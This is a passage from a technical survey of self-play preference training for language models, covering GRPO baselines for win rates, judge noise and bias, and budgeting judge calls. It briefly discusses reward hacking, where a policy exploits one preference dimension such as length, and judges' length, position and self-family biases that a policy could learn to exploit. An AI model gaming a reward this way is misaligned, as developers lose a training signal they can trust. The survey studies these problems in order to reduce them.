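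Skipping pairs can also change the sum of the win rates, unless every response takes part in the same number of comparisons. In a knockout tournament, the winners take part in more. Suppose a beats b, c beats d, and a beats c in the final. The win rates are 1, 0, 1/2 and 0, so their mean is 0.375 instead of 1/2. These rates also no longer estimate win rates against the policy, because opponents in the final are better than average. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge compares sets of responses over several rounds and keeps only the winners, which takes 21 calls per prompt instead of the 28 needed for all pairs.

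*IRPM* (2026) describes a scheme that takes even less compute, in which one response from the group serves as an anchor for the others. A baseline of one half is right only on average over many anchors. If the anchor is very good, the other responses may win only 20% of the time. A leave-one-out mean over the remaining responses adjusts to the anchor, and it is unbiased because one response's result doesn't affect another's once the anchor is fixed.

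Advantages that add up to zero can still have the wrong sign. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) expresses a response's reward minus the group mean as the average of its differences from every response in the group, then gives less weight to pairs with uncertain rewards. In the paper's example, three responses have estimated rewards of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, so the middle one falls just below the mean, with an advantage of −0.0067. The first reward is the most uncertain, and giving its comparisons less weight changes the middle advantage to +0.0025, while the three advantages still add up to zero. Skipping a comparison gives it a weight of zero, so the choice of pairs can also determine whether training makes a middling response more or less likely.

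### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

A baseline must not depend on the response under evaluation, but the leave-one-out baseline for win rates does, because when one response wins a comparison, another's win rate falls. For win rates, this dependence only introduces a constant factor. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a general identity that explains this result and shows that the same baseline badly distorts other rewards.

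They describe each response with two quantities. Its own value, own(y), is the reward it can expect for itself. Its externality, ext(y), is the total reward the other members of its group can expect, given that y is among them. Apart from a constant factor, the expected update is

E[(own(y) + α ext(y)) ∇log π(y)].

The true gradient of the group's average reward has α = 1. A baseline that ignores the group gives α = 0, while the group mean and leave-one-out baselines both give α = −1/(K − 1). α is negative for the last two because they subtract the other responses' rewards, including any part that y caused. With an ordinary reward, y doesn't affect the other responses' rewards, so ext(y) is constant and α makes no difference.

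Win rates are the antisymmetric case, in which one response gains what another loses. The total is K/2, so ext(y) = K/2 − own(y). The bracket then becomes (1 − α) own(y) plus a constant. With α = −1/(K − 1), the multiplier is K/(K − 1), as in the direct calculation.

A diversity bonus is usually symmetric, meaning that two responses that differ from each other both receive it. In that case, ext(y) equals own(y) plus a constant, and the multiplier is 1 + α, which is 2 for the true gradient but (K − 2)/(K − 1) for GRPO. GRPO therefore gives the bonus 3/7 of its correct weight with eight responses, 1/3 with four, and zero with two.

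If the judge prefers the first of two responses with probability 0.6 and each receives a diversity bonus of 0.3, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.7. The group mean is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.1 and -0.1. They would be the same with no bonus or with a bonus of 3 for each response.

Gao and colleagues call within-group win rates "harmless alone", but a group baseline can underweight other terms in the reward. Suppose the reward is a round-robin win rate among K responses minus a KL penalty. The penalty depends only on the response itself, so a group baseline leaves its weight unchanged while multiplying the win rate by K/(K − 1). The penalty then has only (K − 1)/K of its intended strength relative to the win rate, which is half with two responses and seven eighths with eight. Developers can avoid this by subtracting one half from the win rate and a leave-one-out mean from the penalty.

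The correction that Gao and colleagues propose, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole group:

A_i = R(group) − (K/(K − 1)) × R(group without i),

where R is the total reward of a set of responses. For pairwise rewards, the second term takes no extra judge calls, because the program can delete one row and one column from a table of results it already has. With only two responses, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so Team-GRPO uses a baseline estimated from the other response and the rest of the batch.

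They tested it by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, the model had to reproduce the distribution of answers from people in a given country. On NoveltyBench, it answered each open-ended prompt ten times, and the benchmark counted the distinct answers and measured the usefulness of the whole set.

| Measure | Untrained model | GRPO, K = 2 | Team-GRPO, K = 2 | GRPO, K = 8 | Team-GRPO, K = 8 |
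|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on GlobalOpinionQA | 0.197 | 0.491 | 0.081 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| Distinct answers out of ten | 4.33 | 2.65 | 4.56 | 3.51 | 4.55 |
| Usefulness of the set | 4.01 | 3.44 | 4.61 | 4.12 | 4.68 |
| Quality of the first answer | 7.58 | 9.04 | 8.51 | 9.07 | 8.70 |

With two responses per prompt, GRPO left the model worse than before training on everything except the quality of a single answer. Asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model chose 23 seven times out of ten. Its first answers were better than Team-GRPO's, though, so someone who needs one good answer and no variety might still prefer it. Team-GRPO's updates also have 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of RLOO's for groups of four or more.

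Applying Team-GRPO to the win rates themselves would be a serious mistake. The win rates total K/2 with the response and (K − 1)/2 without it, so the formula gives K/2 − K/2 = 0 for every response. The same cancellation occurs when a program omits the stop-gradient in self-play.

Gao and colleagues also give an estimator for α = 0, which rewards each response for its own result and holds the others fixed. The baseline for each response is the mean reward of the others, recalculated without that response in the group. For round-robin win rates, this baseline is again one half. A reward that combines win rates with diversity therefore needs a baseline of one half for the win rates and Team-GRPO for the diversity.

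### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with two responses, this division leaves only the sign of the advantage, so the better response gets +1 and the worse one gets −1.

Suppose the judge prefers the first of two responses with probability 0.51. The rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.01, so the first response's advantage is 0.01/0.01 = 1. If the probability is 0.99, the advantage is 0.49/0.49 = 1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the update would be 49 times as large at 0.99 as at 0.51.

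Using single votes as rewards avoids the problem. One response gets 1 and the other gets 0, so dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 only doubles every advantage. A response that the judge prefers 51% of the time still loses 49% of the votes, so its average update stays small. Vojnovic and Yun prove that for groups of two, the objective matches that of the preference game, up to constants, if the preference probability is the chance that one reward exceeds the other. That chance equals the judge's actual preference when the rewards are votes, but it becomes 1 for a response with a fixed reward of 0.51, because 0.51 always exceeds 0.49.

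Such rounding can change the policy that training produces. In the earlier example with three types of rater, one response had a lower equilibrium probability than the other two because some majorities were larger than others. Treating every majority as unanimous makes the three contests equally one-sided, so each response's equilibrium probability becomes one third.

In larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to prompts on which the responses barely differ. If eight responses are equally good and each pair gets one vote, each win rate is the average of seven coin flips, and the standard deviation within the group is typically about 0.19. The standard deviation is 0.33 if the judge instead ranks the eight responses perfectly, with seven wins for the best and none for the worst. Even without the division, the prompt with equally good responses produces updates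 more than half as large as those from the prompt with ranked responses, and the division makes them equally large.

Filtering out uninformative groups doesn't help when the responses in a group are judged in a round robin. DAPO, one of the GRPO variants compared in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), skips groups in which every response gets the same reward. Against a fixed opponent that the policy beats 95% of the time, with one vote per response, DAPO would skip about 66% of groups of eight because all eight votes would be wins. But a round robin of eight always has some spread, because its 28 wins can't be divided equally among eight responses. DAPO would therefore keep every prompt, including those on which the votes are pure chance.

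The same paper gives the best argument for dividing by the standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards with success rate p, the division changes the objective from p to an arcsine function of p, whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). This gives more weight to prompts on which the policy nearly always or nearly never succeeds. Against a fixed opponent, it offsets some of the saturation, so the signal at a 95% win rate is 2.3 times weaker than in an even contest, instead of 5.3 times. The division increases the signal relative to a KL penalty outside the reward, but it doesn't make small improvements easier to detect, because the noise grows by the same factor. Self-play doesn't need this adjustment, because the average win rate is one half on every prompt.

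Win rates also share a scale from 0 to 1, unlike reward model scores. Leaving out the division is the better default for self-play with win rates.

### Several preference dimensions

The case for rescaling is stronger when a judge produces several scores on different scales. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that compares responses along several learned dimensions. Each response has two numbers per dimension, a and b, and its score against another response is

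s(y_i, y_j) = b_i a_j − a_i b_j.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of each dimension's score, so every dimension is antisymmetric and can represent cycles. The model multiplies each score by a prompt-dependent weight, adds the results and applies σ to get the preference probability.

Their method, GPRL, keeps the dimensions separate for longer. It samples eight responses and does the following:

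1. In each dimension, it averages a response's scores against the other seven.
2. It subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation in that dimension.
3. It multiplies the results by the prompt's weights and adds them up to get the advantage.

The subtraction in step 2 has no effect because antisymmetric scores already average zero within the group, but the division can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose a response averages +0.30 in one dimension and −0.06 in another, with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.03 and equal weights. The plain sum is +0.24, while the rescaled sum is 1 − 2 = −1. Training would make the response less likely even though its combined score against the group is positive.

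Umer and colleagues accept this to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy improves its score along one dimension, such as length, and neglects the rest. They prove that GPRL gives such a policy a lower advantage whenever its weighted losses in the other dimensions exceed its weighted gain in the first. Any weighted sum has this property, so the benefit depends on whether rescaling produces better weights.

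GPRL also monitors each dimension's share of the variance. If the shares drift too far from their starting values, a controller reduces the weight of the dimensions whose shares have grown and strengthens the KL penalty.

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared GPRL with GRPO trained on a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an automated judge to compare responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rates below are corrected for response length.

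| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model | 41.92% | 7.69 | 35.41 |
| SPPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model | 42.55% | 8.02 | 36.14 |
| GPRL with three dimensions | 56.51% | 8.33 | 37.98 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the preference model. With one dimension, GPRL is ordinary GRPO on that dimension's score, and reached 44.21% on AlpacaEval. Two dimensions raised this to 51.86% and three to 56.51%, but six gave 55.74%. Umer and colleagues suspect that the extra dimensions contain mostly noise, which the division amplifies.

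Using one standard deviation for all three dimensions, instead of a separate one for each, lowered the win rate to 52.34% and made responses about 30% longer. The controller made little difference in the first epoch but added 3.67 points by the third and 8.65 by the fifth.

These results come from one base model, one set of preference data and an automated judge with known biases towards length and style. The comparison of standard deviations supports separate scales over a shared one, but it does not show whether rescaling is better than using the preference model's scores unscaled, because it did not test a version without division.

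## Measuring and reducing the noise in an estimated win rate

Even with the right baseline, an advantage is only as accurate as the win rate P(y ≻ ν) used to compute it. Developers never observe this win rate directly, so they estimate it from a few verdicts against a few opponents. Most of the variation in those verdicts is unrelated to the response's quality.

### Three sources of variance

Take one response y from the policy, one response y' from the opponent, and one vote v, which is 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 otherwise. The law of total variance splits the variance of v into three parts:

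Var(v) = Var[P(y ≻ ν)] + E[Var(P(y ≻ y') | y)] + E[P(y ≻ y')(1 − P(y ≻ y'))].

The first part of the variance comes from real differences between the policy's responses, which are the signal needed for training. The second comes from the random draw of the opponent's response y', since the same response y does better against a weak y' than against a strong one. The third comes from the judge's randomness and equals P(y ≻ y')(1 − P(y ≻ y')).

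In self-play, the average vote is one half, so the total variance of a single vote is always 0.25. If the true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, the signal accounts for 0.0225 of that variance and the noise for 0.2275, about ten times as much. Averaging over ten opponents, with one vote each, reduces the noise variance to 0.02275, about the same as the signal.

To separate the two kinds of noise, suppose half the policy's responses are good and half are weak. The judge prefers a good response to a weak one 80% of the time and is indifferent between two of the same kind. Good responses then win 65% of the time and weak ones 35%, which gives the standard deviation of 0.15. The random choice of opponent response contributes a variance of 0.0225, and the judge's randomness contributes 0.205. The judge's share is 82% of the total variance of 0.25, which also includes 0.0225 from differences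 between the responses being scored.

The noise from sampling the opponent's response is as large as the signal here because both responses come from the same distribution, so variation in the quality of either one affects the result equally. In self-play, this noise can exceed the signal, for instance when preferences form a cycle, but it can't be smaller.

Developers can measure all three parts of the variance on a sample of prompts by judging each response against two opponents, with two identical calls for each. Identical calls disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), so the variance from the judge's randomness is half the rate of disagreement. In the example, identical calls would disagree 41% of the time. The signal is the covariance between a response's results against its two opponents, and the rest of the variance comes from which opponents were drawn.

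*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a similar measure, the flip rate, as one minus the share of the most common outcome when the same judge repeats the same comparison. Without ties, a flip rate of f corresponds to a variance of f(1 − f) for that pair. Short tests make judges look more consistent than they are. Over ten trials, a judge that decides by tossing a fair coin has an average flip rate of 0.38 instead of 0.5.

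### More opponents, more votes or probabilities

For the policy with good and weak responses, the signal is 0.0225, and different ways of judging a response leave different amounts of noise:

| Method | Judge calls per response | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|
| One opponent, one vote | 1 | 0.2275 |
| One opponent, two votes | 2 | 0.125 |
| Two opponents, one vote each | 2 | 0.114 |
| One opponent, ten votes | 10 | 0.043 |
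| Ten opponents, one vote each | 10 | 0.023 |
| One opponent, exact probability | 1 | 0.0225 |

Repeated votes on the same pair reduce only the judge's randomness, while votes against new opponents also reduce the randomness from sampling opponents. An exact preference probability removes the judge's randomness in a single call, which makes it as informative as ten votes against ten different opponents.

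A trained preference model can supply such a probability directly. In SPPO, Wu and colleagues use PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that outputs a relative score for two responses, and convert this score into a probability with a logistic function. With a prompted language model, developers can read the probabilities of the two possible verdicts before the model samples one.

The probability helps only if it matches how often the judge would prefer each response. If an overconfident model reports 0.99 for an 80% preference, its output is close to a 0-or-1 vote. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the probabilities are also close to 0 or 1. Most of the randomness is in the reasoning, so developers would have to average several complete runs to reduce it.

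Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely token, doesn't reduce the total variance in self-play, because the votes are still 0 or 1 and their variance is still 0.25. The variance that came from the judge's randomness moves into the other two terms. In the example, good responses now always beat weak ones, and small details of wording decide contests between equally good responses, with the same result every time a pair is judged. Zero temperature also turns an 80% preference into a unanimous one, which can change the equilibrium.

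A temperature of zero doesn't make verdicts fully repeatable either. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran comparisons ten times at this setting with two judges from different model families, and both sometimes changed their verdicts. One judge had a flip rate of 2.86%. If the paper defines flip rate as above, these flips add at most 0.028 to the variance, far less than the 0.205 in the example.

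### Giving every response the same opponents

When all the responses in a group face the same opponents, a strong opponent lowers every win rate together, and a leave-one-out baseline subtracts the shared drop. In the example, this removes all the noise due to sampling opponents from comparisons within the group, because opponents differ only in quality. The noise falls from 0.0225 to zero with exact probabilities but only from 0.2275 to 0.205 with votes, so sharing opponents is mainly worthwhile once the judge returns probabilities. If preferences formed a cycle, some of the noise from sampling opponents would remain, because each opponent would lower some responses' win rates more than others.

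A constant baseline of one half loses this benefit because, as with a single anchor response, it can't adjust to the opponents drawn.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) analyses the same idea for agents whose tasks involve random events. Every attempt in a group faces the same events. With a leave-one-out baseline, the gradient is correct on average whether or not the attempts share events. The proof also covers shared opponents if they come from a frozen policy and the responses are sampled independently of them. The proof does not cover dividing by the group's standard deviation, because sharing changes how the standard deviation varies. With that division, sharing changed the average update only in the third decimal place in the paper's small test problem.

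### One comparison, two gradients

In the Nash-MD update of Munos and colleagues, the result of a comparison multiplies only the gradient of log π(y|x). Generating the opponent's response y' takes as much compute as generating y, but the update doesn't make y' more or less likely. In a round robin, the policy's scored responses are compared with each other, so each comparison can contribute to the estimated win rates of two responses.

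Write s_i for ∇log π(y_i|x). With a baseline of one half, the gradient estimate for a group is

g = (1/K) Σ (ŵ_i − 1/2) s_i = (1/(K(K − 1))) Σ (v_ij − 1/2) s_i,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. Each comparison appears twice, once for each response. Since v_ji − 1/2 = −(v_ij − 1/2), the two terms combine into (v_ij − 1/2)(s_i − s_j), which gives

g = (1/(K(K − 1))) Σ (v_ij − 1/2)(s_i − s_j), summed over pairs with i < j.

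Each vote therefore moves the parameters towards the winning response and away from the losing one. If both responses have the same gradient, the comparison has no effect.

For a single comparison, the gradient estimate is half of (v − 1/2)(s_1 − s_2). Suppose the policy in the example has one parameter, which sets the log-odds of producing a good response. Then s is +1/2 for a good response and −1/2 for a weak one, and the true gradient is 0.075. Updating on only the first response gives an estimate with variance 0.057, while updating on both reduces the variance to 0.026 using the same two responses and judge call.

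The saving holds generally in self-play with votes, because (v − 1/2)² is always 1/4 and the average squared length of s_1 − s_2 is twice that of s_1. Halving the product therefore gives an estimate whose average squared length is exactly half of what it would be with only one response updated. Nash-MD can't use this shortcut unchanged, because its opponent's responses come from a mixture and crediting them in the same way would bias the gradient.

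*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary GRPO also has a pairwise structure, which makes its gradient a U-statistic, the average of a function over all pairs in a sample. In the leave-one-out version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the reward difference r_i − r_j replaces v_ij − 1/2.

The standard decomposition of a U-statistic separates errors due to individual responses, which typically shrink in proportion to 1/√K, from errors due to particular pairs, which typically shrink in proportion to 1/K. When the judge votes independently on each pair, its randomness contributes only to the pair errors, so enlarging a round robin reduces judge noise faster than it reduces the noise from sampling responses. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, as groups grow, GRPO becomes as accurate as an algorithm with access to the true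 value, which self-play already has when it uses a baseline of one half.

Comparing all pairs is also better than fixing a few pairs in advance. *ViRA* (2026), which trains visual agents, analyzes a related estimator that combines attempts at different versions of a task. It proves that averaging over every combination never increases the variance in any direction of the parameter space. The same argument applies to a round robin, which averages over all the ways of splitting a group into pairs.

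However, 28 comparisons among eight responses are less informative than 28 comparisons among fresh responses. Suppose the one-parameter policy now produces good responses 80% of the time:

| Comparisons | Responses | Judge calls | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs | 8 | 4 | 0.0044 |
| Round robin | 8 | 28 | 0.0012 |
| Twenty-eight separate pairs | 56 | 28 | 0.0006 |

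The round robin makes seven times as many calls as the four separate pairs but reduces the variance by a factor of 3.7.

The advantages within a group are also correlated. Round-robin win rates always add up to K/2, so the variance of their sum is zero:

0 = K Var(ŵ) + K(K − 1) Cov(ŵ_i, ŵ_j).

The correlation between any two advantages in a group of K responses is −1/(K − 1), which is −1 for two responses and −0.14 for eight. A mistaken vote raises one response's advantage and lowers another's by the same amount. The correlation doesn't bias the gradient, but it means that eight advantages from one prompt are not independent measurements. To compute an error bar for the gradient, developers should treat all the responses to a prompt as one observation.

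### More prompts instead of more opponents

Suppose developers can afford N votes and compare each response with m separate opponents, so they can score N/m responses. In the example, the mean squared advantage of each response is 0.0225 + 0.2275/m. Averaging over all the responses, and using this as a rough guide to the noise in the gradient, gives

(0.0225m + 0.2275)/N.

For N judge calls, the variance of the estimated win rate is 0.25/N with one opponent per response and 0.45/N with ten. Scoring ten responses to different prompts once each is therefore better than scoring one response ten times, because extra opponents can't reduce the noise from sampling prompts and responses. However, the policy has to generate more responses, which may cost more than the judge calls.

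More prompts help only if the errors average out, which requires the update to be proportional to the advantage. If a method divides by the group's standard deviation, or trains only on the apparent best and worst responses, noise can also shift the average update. Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction for rewards that depend on the group. The extra variance of their Team-GRPO shrinks with more prompts per step, but GRPO's bias does not. In their exact calculations, that bias produced relative errors of 39% to 86%.

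### Errors that do not average out

A judge might add 0.05 to the win probability of the longer response and subtract 0.05 from that of the shorter one. A response longer than 80% of the policy's other responses would then gain 0.03 on average. If its true advantage is −0.02, its measured advantage would approach +0.01 with more votes. Averaging 10,000 votes instead of ten would raise the chance of getting the wrong sign from about half to about 98%.

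Judging each pair in both orders doesn't remove length bias, because the order doesn't change which response is longer. For the same reason, checking that the two results add up to 1 doesn't reveal the bias. Wu and colleagues suspect that PairRM has this bias.

Position bias is easier to detect. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from judges from four open-weight model families. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the preference in 55.4% of pairs. If order made no difference and each verdict independently favored a given response with probability p, the two verdicts would conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

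If a bias adds d to the first response's win probability and subtracts d from the second's, the conflict rate rises to 2p(1 − p) + 2d². If every pair were otherwise evenly matched, a conflict rate of 55.4% would require a d of about 0.16, so the response in the favoured position would win 66% of the time. If some pairs were unevenly matched, the typical bias would have to be larger.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* found no such effect when it compared two models in both orders. The flip rates were almost identical, at 2.86% and 2.89%, and the same model won overall in all ten re-runs in either order. But one model was much stronger than the other, which could have outweighed a preference for one position. Self-play contests are much closer, so the result from Awuni and colleagues is probably a better guide to the risk during training.

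When developers judge both orders to cancel position bias, the second vote also reduces random noise. In the example, it does so almost as much as a vote against a new opponent would, so developers who were going to make two calls anyway lose little by using the second to swap the order. The cancellation is only approximate if the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds instead of the probability. A log-odds bias of 0.8 turns a true preference of 0.90 into 0.95 in one order and 0.80 in the other, which average 0.88. Strong preferences therefore look slightly weaker than they are, but close contests stay near one half.

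Judges may also favour responses that resemble their own. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from all four model families they tested favoured responses from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. If this lift were equal for every response, it would cancel in self-play, where both responses come from the same model. But the lift was closely related to how probable the text was under the judge model, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that this probability causes the preference. If it does, a judge could still prefer some of the policy's responses because they are closer to the judge's own style.

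*ARC* (2026) tries to keep such preferences out of the advantage by changing which responses are in the group. Its simplified analysis divides the variance of a reward into noise among responses that use the same strategy and differences between strategies due to the reward model's bias. If every response in the group uses the same strategy, the bias shifts all their rewards equally, and subtracting the group baseline removes it. This also removes any real difference in quality between strategies, so the policy no longer learns which strategy is best.

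Another option is to train a better judge. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a judge in three stages, one of which aimed to reduce bias by using examples with changes in features such as order, length and formatting. Their 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of a test set, compared with 69.6% for the model they started from. Without that stage, agreement was still 75.7%. But overall agreement is a poor measure of bias, because two judges can be right equally often even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other always errs in favour of longer responses. The small difference therefore doesn't show that the stage failed.

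### How often the advantage has the wrong sign

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive the chance that GRPO gives a response the correct sign. For a response whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group mean, the probability is

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/K)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true rewards divided by the variance of the judge's errors. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

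If the error includes the randomness in which opponent is drawn, the ratio in the example is 0.0225/0.2275, or about 0.1, with one vote per response. For a group of eight, the formula then gives a 63% chance that the advantage has the correct sign. This rises to 86% with ten opponents per response and 95% with 24. The normal approximation can be checked against the exact result for a baseline of one half, where a response with a true win rate of 65% gets a positive advantage whenever it wins its single vote, which is exactly 65% of the time.

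A wrong sign in 35% of cases does not bias a plain policy gradient. The response receives an advantage of +0.5 in 65% of cases and −0.5 in the rest, so the average is still the correct +0.15. Noisy signs do more damage when a method uses them to select training examples, since a response that looks bad by chance may never get another comparison.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how inconsistent judges are in practice. They wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes, produced 55 versions of each that changed the presentation but not the substance, and had three language models score them out of ten at temperature zero. The models also scored each original plan five times. For medium- and high-quality plans, the variance across repeated scores averaged between 0.22 and 0.62, depending on group size, and the variance across presentations averaged between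 0.59 and 1.28.

Gemini 3 Flash gave identical scores on repeated calls with the same text, but its scores for different presentations of the same plan had a variance of up to 1.72. Repeated calls alone would have made it look perfectly reliable. The three-part decomposition would count this sensitivity to presentation as a real difference between responses, because the judge scores the same wording the same way every time. The "signal" therefore includes anything the judge consistently scores higher, even if developers don't want the policy to learn it. These were individual scores for an unusual task, so the effect may be larger or smaller for pairwise verdicts on ordinary prompts.

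### What SPPO's experiment shows about sample size

Wu and colleagues tested whether a more precise estimate of the win rate improves training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with SPPO for three rounds, estimating each win rate from either two or five responses, and evaluated the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate, K = 2 | Length-controlled win rate, K = 5 | Raw win rate, K = 2 | Raw win rate, K = 5 |
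|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85% | 24.79% | 23.53% | 23.51% |
| 2 | 26.91% | 26.89% | 27.24% | 27.62% |
| 3 | 28.26% | 28.53% | 28.22% | 31.02% |

"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" concludes that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimated win rate, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. For both values of K, the model generated five responses per prompt and was trained on the ones with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores against all five. K affected only the win rates then assigned to these two responses.

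The estimated win rates may have hardly changed between K = 5 and K = 2. SPPO includes each response's comparison with itself, which counts as one half. Suppose the best of five responses beats the others with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With K = 5, its estimated win rate is the average of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.70. With K = 2, it is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, which is also 0.70. Using PairRM's probabilities had also already removed the randomness of individual votes.

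The raw win rates differ by 2.8 points after the third round, but the model trained with K = 5 also wrote longer responses, averaging 2,163 characters compared with 1,961 for K = 2. Controlling for length reduces the gap to 0.27 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if each counted as one vote, a win rate near 30% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. A stronger test would generate only two responses per prompt when K = 2, so that the smaller sample also affected which responses the model trained on.

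## Budgeting judge calls

Comparing every pair of responses in a group of eight takes 28 judge calls per prompt, while a scalar reward model computes eight scores. With 512 prompts per update, the totals are 14,336 comparisons and 4,096 scores. The gap widens with larger groups because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size.

| Scheme | Judge calls per prompt | Calls per update (K = 8, 512 prompts) | Calls per update in both orders | Successive rounds |
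|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | K | 4,096 | – | 1 |
| Round robin | K(K − 1)/2 | 14,336 | 28,672 | 1 |
| One anchor response from the group | K − 1 | 3,584 | 7,168 | 1 |
| Knockout | K − 1 | 3,584 | 7,168 | 3 |
| Knockout with seeding | 2K − 2 | 7,168 | 14,336 | 4 |
| m outside opponents per response | Km | 4,096m | 8,192m | 1 |

The number of calls understates the compute that comparisons use, because the judge reads two responses per call. In a round robin among eight responses, it reads 56 responses per prompt, seven times as many as a scalar reward model. Using outside opponents also requires generating their responses. If all eight responses face the same two opponent responses, generation rises by a quarter, but if each faces its own two, generation triples. Using stored responses from a frozen reference policy avoids most of this extra generation.

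A judge that reasons before giving a verdict also delays each policy update. If each verdict takes 30 seconds and the hardware can run 1,024 judge calls at once, a round robin takes seven minutes per update, and an anchor or a knockout takes two. With enough hardware to run every call at once, the round robin would take 30 seconds, but the knockout would still take 90 seconds because each of its three rounds depends on the results of the previous one.

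In reported experiments, training on comparisons took much longer than training on individual scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, found that training on round-robin win rates took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. In *Tournament-GRPO*, training took 11.5 hours with individual scoring and 88.6 hours with a round robin, which was nearly eight times as long for 3.5 times as many calls. A single knockout took 59.7 hours, even though it made one fewer call per prompt than individual scoring. Call counts give only a first estimate of training time, so it helps to time a real update before choosing a scheme.

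### One anchor for the whole group

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a creative-writing model with a method they call Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). It handles each prompt as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of responses, for example 16.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the anchor.
3. The judge compares the others with the anchor. It is a 32-billion-parameter model that writes a critique and then scores both responses from 0 to 10.
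4. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it outscores the anchor and −1 otherwise.
5. If the group's average advantage is above 0.6 or below −0.6, the program drops the prompt from the update.

An advantage of +1 or −1 equals 2 × (vote − 1/2), so BRPO uses the self-play baseline of one half and doubles the result. Since the anchor is a random sample from the policy, each vote is an unbiased estimate of the response's win rate against the policy, at least before the program drops any prompts.

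Comparing responses only with an anchor saves judge calls but gives less information about how the other responses compare with each other. Suppose eight responses have a strict order and the judge always follows it. A random anchor is the best or the worst a quarter of the time, and then all seven votes agree and reveal nothing about the order of the other seven responses. An anchor in fourth or fifth place reveals the order of 12 of the 21 pairs among the others. On average, a random anchor reveals the order of seven pairs.

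Step 5 removes the least informative groups, but only after the program has generated and judged their responses. With a strict order and 16 responses, it drops the prompt for seven of the 16 possible anchors, which wastes 44% of the generation and judging. This counts the anchor's own advantage as −1, because it does not outscore itself. A noisy judge would produce fewer lopsided groups.

A middling anchor would be better than a random one. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) recommends this for a related problem, ranking 22 models on 750 prompts. Comparing every model with one anchor takes 16,500 comparisons there, while comparing all pairs takes 173,250. A benchmark can reuse the same anchor model, but in training nobody knows which response is middling until the judge has compared the responses. Jia and colleagues also considered using a good response from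 an earlier round as the anchor, but rejected the idea because the policy soon produces better ones.

Graded verdicts recover much of the lost information. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random anchor but has the judge compare each response with it on several criteria, giving a verdict from −2 to +2 on each. The reward is the weighted average of these verdicts. If the anchor is the best response in the group, a response that loses to it narrowly might get −0.3 and one that loses badly −1.8, whereas votes would give both −1.

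On a test set of 211 writing prompts, BRPO raised the untrained model's score from 1.23 to 3.84, while GRPO with a scalar reward model reached 2.83 and sometimes produced gibberish. When both methods started from a fine-tuned model, the scores were much closer, at 3.93 for BRPO and 3.69 for GRPO. In a human evaluation of 166 responses from those two models, BRPO won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

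These comparisons changed both the judge and the algorithm, so they don't isolate the loss caused by the anchor. *IRPM* makes the same criticism, saying that nobody had quantified the loss from using one reference response instead of all pairs.

Writing-Zero suggests that repeated votes are a poor use of the budget. Eight votes per pair raised the judge's accuracy on creative writing only from 57.5% to 59.2%, and training with two votes per comparison raised the policy's score only from 3.84 to 3.86. BRPO also gives a response +1 only if it wins every vote. With two independent votes, a response as good as the anchor therefore gets +1 only a quarter of the time, and its average advantage is −0.5 instead of zero.

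### Knockouts

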